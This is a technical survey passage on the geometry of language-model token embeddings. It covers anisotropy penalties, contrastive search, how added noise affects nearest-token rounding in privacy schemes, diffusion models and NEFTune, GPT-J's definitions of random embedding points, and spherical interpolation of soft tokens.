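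Gao and colleagues, whose 2019 paper blamed rare tokens for off-centre embeddings, proposed a penalty to counter the effect. During training it adds the average cosine similarity between all pairs of different tokens, multiplied by a constant γ. If m is the average of the N token vectors after scaling each to length 1, the penalty equals

γ (‖m‖² − 1/N).

The penalty's gradient pushes every vector away from the common direction m. In experiments, the penalty raised a standard translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by about one point.

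A weakness of this penalty is that it depends only on m, so it is at its minimum whenever the scaled vectors average to zero. This would happen if half of the vocabulary pointed in one direction and the other half in the opposite direction, even though every token would then have a cosine similarity of 1 with the rest of its half. *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (2020) proved that vectors can still crowd together under this penalty and proposed a different one.

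Later work has also weakened the case for using the penalty. Subtracting the average vector after training, as Biś and colleagues did, has much the same effect and takes a single step. In the large models that Jia and colleagues measured, the input embeddings have so little average similarity that the penalty would have almost nothing to remove.

### Contrastive search

Su and colleagues applied a similar idea to text generation in 2022. A model that always chooses the most probable next token tends to fall into loops. Their method, contrastive search, takes the few most probable candidates, computes the hidden state that each would have, and compares it with the hidden states of all the earlier tokens in the text. It then chooses the candidate with the highest

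(1 − α) × probability − α × highest cosine similarity to an earlier token.

The penalty depends on differences between cosine similarities, which anisotropy shrinks. Suppose α = 0.6, a candidate that repeats earlier text has probability 0.5, and a new one has probability 0.3. In a model without a shared direction, their highest similarities might be 0.9 and 0.4. If a shared direction accounts for 95% of every vector's squared length, these become 0.995 and 0.97, so the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.025.

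| Candidate | Score, no shared direction | Score, 95% shared |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.34 | −0.40 |
| New word | −0.12 | −0.46 |

The same penalty prevents repetition in the first model but not in the second. Su and colleagues found similarities above 0.95 between the tokens of a sentence in GPT-2's last layer, so before applying the penalty they trained the model further with a loss that pushed the hidden states of different tokens apart.

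Su and Collier revisited the question later in 2022 with models for 16 languages. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 were anisotropic by their measure, and contrastive search worked on the others without extra training. In 12 of the 16 languages, human judges rated its output about as good as human writing. Their result on anisotropy agrees with Machina and Mercer's later finding that the large Pythia models are isotropic, and it suggests that early conclusions about language models in general relied too much on GPT-2.

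In another comparison, Su and Xu found that contrastive search scored worse than a rival method, contrastive decoding, on an automatic measure of resemblance to human text, but human judges clearly preferred contrastive search. Su is an author of all three studies, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Contrastive search is also slower than ordinary sampling because the model has to process every candidate before choosing one.

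## Adding noise and sampling random points

Unlike the optimisation methods above, which move a vector in directions chosen to lower a loss, random noise moves it in a direction unrelated to any token. In thousands of dimensions, such a move hardly ever brings the vector closer to another word, so even noise several times longer than the distance between two words usually leaves the nearest word unchanged.

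### The component towards a rival

Let w be the embedding of a word, x the embedding of a rival, and η the noise. Rounding returns x instead of w only if the noisy vector w + η is closer to x, that is, if ‖η‖² is larger than ‖w + η − x‖². Expanding the second square and cancelling ‖η‖² leaves

η · (x − w) > ½ ‖x − w‖².

After noise is added to w, the resulting point is closer to x than to w only if the component of the noise in the direction from w to x is longer than half the distance between them. The rest of the noise is perpendicular to that direction and adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it doesn't affect which point is closer. Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove this condition for noise added to text for privacy in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*.

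With GPT-J's numbers, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Two tokens are typically 1.419 apart, so the component towards a rival must exceed 0.71.
2. Noise of length r in a random direction spreads over 4,096 coordinates. Its component along any one direction has a standard deviation of r/√4096, or r/64.
3. For noise as long as the distance between two words, that is 1.419/64 = 0.022. The rival would need a component 32 times as large, which practically never happens.
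4. There are about 50,000 rivals. On average, one of them wins when each has a chance of 1 in 50,000, which corresponds to 4.1 standard deviations. Setting 4.1 × r/64 equal to 0.71 gives r = 11, about eight times the distance between two words.

This assumes that the direction of the noise is independent of the words and that every competing word is at the typical distance. Less noise is enough to confuse close relatives such as "cat" and "Cat".

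Even if an average of one rival beats w, the word may rarely change, because rivals tend to win together when the noise points away from w. If the tokens' directions from the centroid are perpendicular, the noise's components along them are independent, and the word stays the same about 94% of the time with noise of length 11. That falls to half at a length of about 15.

Adding noise to an ordinary word's embedding almost never makes a glitch token the nearest token, although glitch tokens are closer to an ordinary word than other words are. If the noise is shorter than about 7.5, it would need a component of more than 0.5 towards the centroid, which is at least 4.2 standard deviations. Longer noise has such a component more often, but it also almost always points far enough towards some ordinary token to make that token the nearest.

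Very strong noise favours tokens far from the centroid, because the original word then hardly matters and the token nearest to the noisy point is the one that extends farthest in the direction of the noise. At moderate noise, a token 1.3 from the centroid, near the outer limit in GPT-J, is less likely to be nearest than one at distance 1. It becomes more likely once the noise length exceeds about 17, and dozens of times more likely as the noise grows without limit. The earlier test with random directions was this limiting case.

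### Privacy noise

Someone who sends text to an online model may want to disguise the sensitive words first. In 2020, Feyisetan and colleagues proposed adding noise to each word's static embedding and replacing the word with the one whose embedding is nearest to the noisy vector. As *Driving Context into Text-to-Text Privatization* (2023) explains, the idea came from the protection of location data, with word vectors in place of map coordinates.

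The method satisfies a guarantee called metric privacy. For any two words x and y and any set S of possible outputs,

probability that x gives an output in S ≤ e^(ε d(x, y)) × probability that y gives an output in S.

Here d is the distance between the words, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Ordinary differential privacy, the stricter standard, has a bound of e^ε for every pair of words, whatever their distance. Scaling the bound by distance is meant to let the method replace a word with a similar one.

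The noise has a random direction and a random length that averages n/ε in n dimensions, so its component along any one direction is typically about √n/ε. Asghar and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 random words from large static vocabularies, counting a word's 100 nearest neighbours as close. At every ε, the output was almost always either the original word or a distant one, though one would expect synonyms at intermediate noise levels. The method does behave as expected in one dimension, where adding noise to the number 400,000 and rounding to a whole number often gave a close neighbour.

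The cause is that a word's nearest neighbour is a long way off, while the next ones are hardly any farther. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a word in 300 dimensions has 100 close neighbours at distance 5 and 400,000 unrelated words at distance 7. The condition above gives the average number of each that are closer to the noisy vector than the original word is:

| Noise length | Close neighbours ahead | Unrelated words ahead |
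|---|---|---|
| 8.7 | 0.00003 | 0.0000005 |
| 10.4 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| 12.1 | 0.018 | 0.11 |
| 17.3 | 0.62 | 93 |

Close neighbours are the more likely replacements only while the noise is so weak that the word almost never changes. Once the noise is strong enough to replace the word regularly, unrelated words are more likely because there are so many more of them.

Asghar and colleagues compare this to hiding which US state people live in. Noise that moves a resident of Kansas into another state would move a resident of Hawaii into the Pacific, where the nearest state is still Hawaii. In high dimensions, nearly every word is as isolated as Hawaii. Noise still changes some words, though. In their example text about a patient, with 100-dimensional vectors and ε = 10, "depression" became "evanston", but "oak" became "poplar", which is a reasonable substitute.

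The guarantee still holds, but it can be very weak. With ε = 10 and two words 5 apart, it allows one word to be e⁵⁰ times as likely as the other to produce a given output. *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the related criticism that a metric growing with sentence length can absorb the privacy loss and make ε look small. It also points out that the output always has as many words as the input, and that the total privacy loss grows in proportion to that number.

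Asghar and colleagues propose an extra step after the rounding. In their tests, it made close neighbours appear about as often as expected. Because the step uses only the noisy result, it does not weaken privacy. However, it does not stop privacy loss from growing over a long text.

### Diffusion models that add noise to embeddings

A continuous diffusion language model generates text by starting from random vectors and removing noise in steps until each vector corresponds to a token. During training, the model learns to recover the tokens of real text from embeddings with added noise. Li and colleagues applied this method to word vectors in 2022 with Diffusion-LM.

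In the simplest version, a token's vector u moves in a straight line towards a noise vector z:

s = (1 − γ) u + γ z,

where γ goes from 0 to 1. If both vectors have length 1, the noise is γ/(1 − γ) times as long as what remains of the token. At the halfway point, noise and token are equally long, and by the calculation above the token is still easy to identify.

Jia and colleagues worked out when the token stops being identifiable if candidates are ranked by their angle to s. If N rivals have perpendicular directions in d dimensions, the correct token still ranks first half the time when the noise is about √d/m times as long as the token's part, where m is the average value of the largest of N standard normal numbers. For 4,096 dimensions and about 130,000 tokens, m is 4.44 and the ratio is 14.4. They measured 14.2 on real embeddings, which is good evidence that treating the directions as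 perpendicular works. The same formula gives about 15 for GPT-J's smaller vocabulary. They also found that 10% of tokens had lost first place at a ratio of 10.9, compared with about 8% expected for independent directions. Tokens with similar embeddings probably account for the difference.

A ratio of 14.2 corresponds to γ = 0.934, so rounding still recovers the typical token for the first 93% of the path. A program that spaces its steps evenly therefore takes most of them where rounding would already give the right answer. LLaCO, Jia and colleagues' model, spaces its steps by how far the correct token has fallen in the ranking, measured on a logarithmic scale, so a fall from 1st to 10th place counts for much more than a fall from 1,001st to 1,010th.

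The straight path has another problem when token vectors differ in length. As the token's part shrinks, the vector moves towards the origin, so even without noise it can end up closer to a shorter embedding than to the correct one. Suppose the correct token has length 1 and a perpendicular rival has length 0.8. Once the vector has shrunk to less than 18% of its original length, the rival is nearer by Euclidean distance, although the vector still points in the direction of the correct token. LLaCO therefore scales all vectors to length 1 and moves them along an arc of the sphere. It also starts generation from noise biased towards the embedding of the mask, a special token that stands for a missing word.

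Jia and colleagues retrained the model without each of these features. MATH consists of competition problems, and HumanEval tests short Python programs.

| Version | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Full LLaCO | 62.1% | 48.2% |
| Steps spaced by the chance of still being first | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| Steps spaced by the number of rivals ahead | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Straight path | 59.2% | 43.3% |
| No lean towards the mask | 60.0% | 30.5% |

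The choice of schedule mattered most on MATH. The worst schedule puts nearly all its steps where the original token stops ranking first, so that cannot be the only part of the path that matters. How the ranking changes afterwards seems important too. For noise perpendicular to the token, the ratio of noise to token along the arc is tan(90° × γ), which reaches 14.2 at γ = 0.955. Tokens already lose first place late in the path, and the arc delays this slightly, so its benefit must come from keeping the length fixed.

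With the full method, the 8-billion-parameter model scored far above the best earlier continuous diffusion model, which got 15.1% on MATH and 20.7% on HumanEval. Dream-7B, which masks whole tokens instead of adding noise to vectors, still scored higher on HumanEval, at 54.3%.

### Noise during fine-tuning

Noise can also improve training. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds it to the input embeddings while teaching language models to follow instructions. For a text of L tokens with d coordinates each, the method draws every coordinate of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by α/√(Ld). The noise for the whole text has a length of about α/√3, however long the text is, and the noise for each token has a length of about α/√(3L). With α = 5 and 100 tokens, each embedding moves by about 0.29.

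Noise this short should not change the nearest token. Jain and colleagues tested this by adding noise to 5,200 training examples and rounding each vector to the nearest token. No token changed for any α up to 15, the highest value they used in training, but some changed at 25 and above. When they did the same to every token in the vocabulary, at most 0.4% changed. These may include Llama 2's untrained tokens for raw bytes, whose vectors are probably very close together.

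They measured the effect with AlpacaEval, in which a model judges whether an answer is better than one from an older OpenAI model. The table gives the percentage of the 805 prompts on which GPT-4 judged Llama 2 7B's answer better.

| Training data | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 29.8 | 64.7 |
| Evol-Instruct | 70.3 | 79.6 |
| ShareGPT | 68.7 | 76.3 |
| OpenPlatypus | 62.0 | 70.6 |

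The gain on Alpaca depends heavily on the judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the score rose from 48.3 to 62.6, less than half as much. Jain and colleagues also used AlpacaEval itself to pick the best of three noise levels, but the levels differed by at most 2 points for Llama 2, so that choice explains little of the gain.

A more serious doubt is that judges like long answers, and training with noise made answers to Alpaca-style prompts almost three times as long. Jain and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-1. Asking the model trained without noise for long and comprehensive answers raised its score from 32.4 to 48.0, and forcing it to write at least 250 tokens raised it to 38.6. The model trained with noise scored 62.0 with answers no longer than the forced ones, so length explains only part of the gain. In a small comparison on 140 prompts, the researchers preferred the noisy model's answer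 for 88 and the other model's for 30. Scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests hardly changed.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the noise stops the model from memorising the exact wording of a small training set. As this would predict, the model trained with noise fitted its training data less closely and did slightly better on a different data set, but they say they have no conclusive explanation. The noise cannot work by swapping words for similar ones, since each noisy vector is still closest to its own token's embedding.

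*Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024) later tested the method on medical language models as a replacement for ordinary instruction training, and reports that α = 5 worked best. However, it prints the scaling factor as √(α/(Ld)), which at α = 5 makes the noise less than half as strong as the original formula does. If the code followed the printed formula, the two results for α = 5 used different amounts of noise.

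### Asking GPT-J to define random points

Rounding assigns a word to every point, but a model can also process the point directly. mwatkins put random vectors into GPT-J in place of a token's embedding and asked for a typical definition of the word. The experiment used 100 random points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000. The answers depended on the distance and fell into a few themes:

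| Distance from centroid | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| up to 0.5 | a person who is a member of a group |
| about 1 | the same, and being in authority, being in some state, being able to do something |
| 2 to 200 | small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, animals, plants, royalty, religious groups |
| above 500 | a person in a group united by a common characteristic |

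The definitions varied most at distances of 5 to 10, while the real tokens are at a distance of 1. The themes come from keyword lists that mwatkins compiled after reading the answers, so other readers might have grouped the answers differently.

*What's up with all the non-Mormons* extends the experiment, with 50 points at each distance, to 16 models: GPT-J, two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four OpenLLaMA models, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. Group membership was the most common theme overall. Eight models defined some points, in identical words, as someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Ten did the same with the Church of England. At large distances, GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models produced nonsense.

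A companion post, *Mapping the semantic void II*, starts from real words instead of random points and moves ten GPT-J embeddings straight towards the centroid or away from it. "Broccoli" was still defined as a vegetable at distances from 0.53 to about 145, and most of the other words also kept a recognisable definition to well beyond 100. As the embeddings moved towards the centroid, definitions usually changed to group membership at distances between 0.47 and 0.64.

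By the one-half rule, a glitch token at the centroid becomes nearer than the word itself at about 0.5. The agreement is probably partly a coincidence, because GPT-J does not compare distances when it reads a vector. Still, both results indicate that a vector needs a sizeable component beyond the one all tokens share to represent a particular word. In a random point, that component is meaningless. At a distance of 1, a random point typically makes an angle of about 86 degrees with even the best-aligned of the 50,257 tokens.

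### Three explanations for the themes

Joseph Miller, a commenter on the first post, attributed the results to layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before every layer uses it. This is plausible at great distances. If an embedding is thousands of times longer than usual, whatever the layers add to it from the rest of the prompt is negligible, so later layers receive almost nothing but the random direction. The argument doesn't work near the centroid, where the vector has a length of about 1.7, close to the usual 2.

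A second explanation is that the model is defining a word it cannot identify. The centroid contains what tokens have in common and nothing that picks one out. Several observations support this:

- Putting nothing between the quotation marks, with no altered embedding at all, produces the same kinds of definition. Pythia 12B gave the one about the Latter-day Saints, and the base version of GPT-4 answered with a person who is not a member of the clergy. This also shows that layer normalisation of unusual vectors cannot be the whole cause.
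- GPT-3 gave similar answers for glitch tokens, which it had barely seen in training. It defined " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a person who does not belong to the dominant culture.
- The wording of the prompt changes the answer. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary", about 90% of points at a distance of 0.1 meant "to be" or "to become". A stable concept at the centre of the space should not depend on this.

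A reader of the 16-model post suggested that the oddly specific answers come from always choosing the most probable next word, which can build a specific phrase out of individually likely steps. A test on GPT-4's base version is consistent with this. Given the start of a definition that broke off after "not a member of the Church", the model continued with "of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" in over 30% of its answers and with "of England" in almost all the rest.

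mwatkins tentatively proposed a third explanation, that the layers of themes reflect a crude map of concepts inside the model, arranged by distance from the centroid. The best evidence for it is that the themes recur in 16 models, but those models learned from similar English text, and GPT-J and Pythia learned from the same collection. The experiment with real words also counts against it, because one direction kept its meaning across distances where random points went through several themes. A vector's direction seems to determine which concept it stands for, and its distance from the centroid seems to determine how clearly it does so.

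The missing-word explanation accounts well for the definitions near the centroid, and layer normalisation probably adds to the effect far from it. Neither explains why small round things and holes are so common in between. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, speculated that vectors at distances of 5 to 10 resemble the model's representation of concepts that take several tokens, such as "spotted salamander", but nobody in these posts tested that.

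### Interpolating between embeddings

Interpolation produces points between two embeddings a and b. The straight-line version is (1 − t) a + t b, with t running from 0 to 1. If a and b are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of the interpolated point is (1 − t)² + t², so the midpoint has a length of about 0.71.

*Mapping the semantic void II* moved from one GPT-J token embedding to another in ten steps, for every pair of its ten words. Between "radio" and "laundry", the distance from the centroid fell from 1.03 to 0.75 at the midpoint, then rose to 1.07. GPT-J's definition usually changed abruptly about halfway, without passing through a blend of the two words. For a few pairs, the definition became generic at the boundary. Between "purple" and "radio", GPT-J defined one point as a person who is not a member of a particular group. This fits the geometry, because when two words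 lie in perpendicular directions from the centroid, their midpoint is as close to the centroid as to either word.

Spherical interpolation follows the arc between the two directions instead:

[sin((1 − t)θ) a + sin(tθ) b] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between a and b. For two vectors of length 1, every point on the arc has length 1, and equal steps in t turn the vector by equal angles. At the midpoint between two perpendicular words, each word is 0.77 away and the centre is 1 away, so the glitch tokens lose their advantage. The straight line distorts direction as well as length. If b is three times as long as a, the halfway mixture has already turned 72 degrees towards b instead of 45.

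Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, applied this to models that fill in several masked words at once. These models can combine parts of two sensible answers into a bad one, such as "Harry Wars" from "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars". A remedy is to replace the mask at each undecided position with a soft token, which mixes the mask's embedding with a weighted average of the likely candidates' embeddings, and run the model again.

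In four models, the average of the candidate embeddings was nearly perpendicular to the mask's embedding, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.074 in absolute value. A linear mixture of the two is therefore too short, so Kawamura and colleagues interpolated along the arc between them and scaled the result to the length of the mask's embedding. They still used ordinary averaging to combine the candidates, whose similarities to each other were between 0.45 and 0.75.

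The table shows two of the larger gains, both obtained with the model filling in four tokens at a time. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and benchmark | Mask left in place | Straight mixture | Spherical mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-2.0 mini, GSM8K | 83.1% | 85.8% | 87.4% |
| Dream, HumanEval | 17.7% | 23.8% | 32.3% |

Many of the other gains were only a point or two, and a few settings showed none. The models had no additional training, so the improvement comes from where the mixed vectors lie.

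The arc has to be centred on the centroid. In GPT-J, two tokens are only about 42 degrees apart when measured from the origin, and the midpoint of an arc around the origin is 0.77 from the centroid, only slightly farther than the 0.71 for a straight line. Subtracting the centroid, interpolating along the arc, and adding the centroid back keeps the point at the usual distance of 1.
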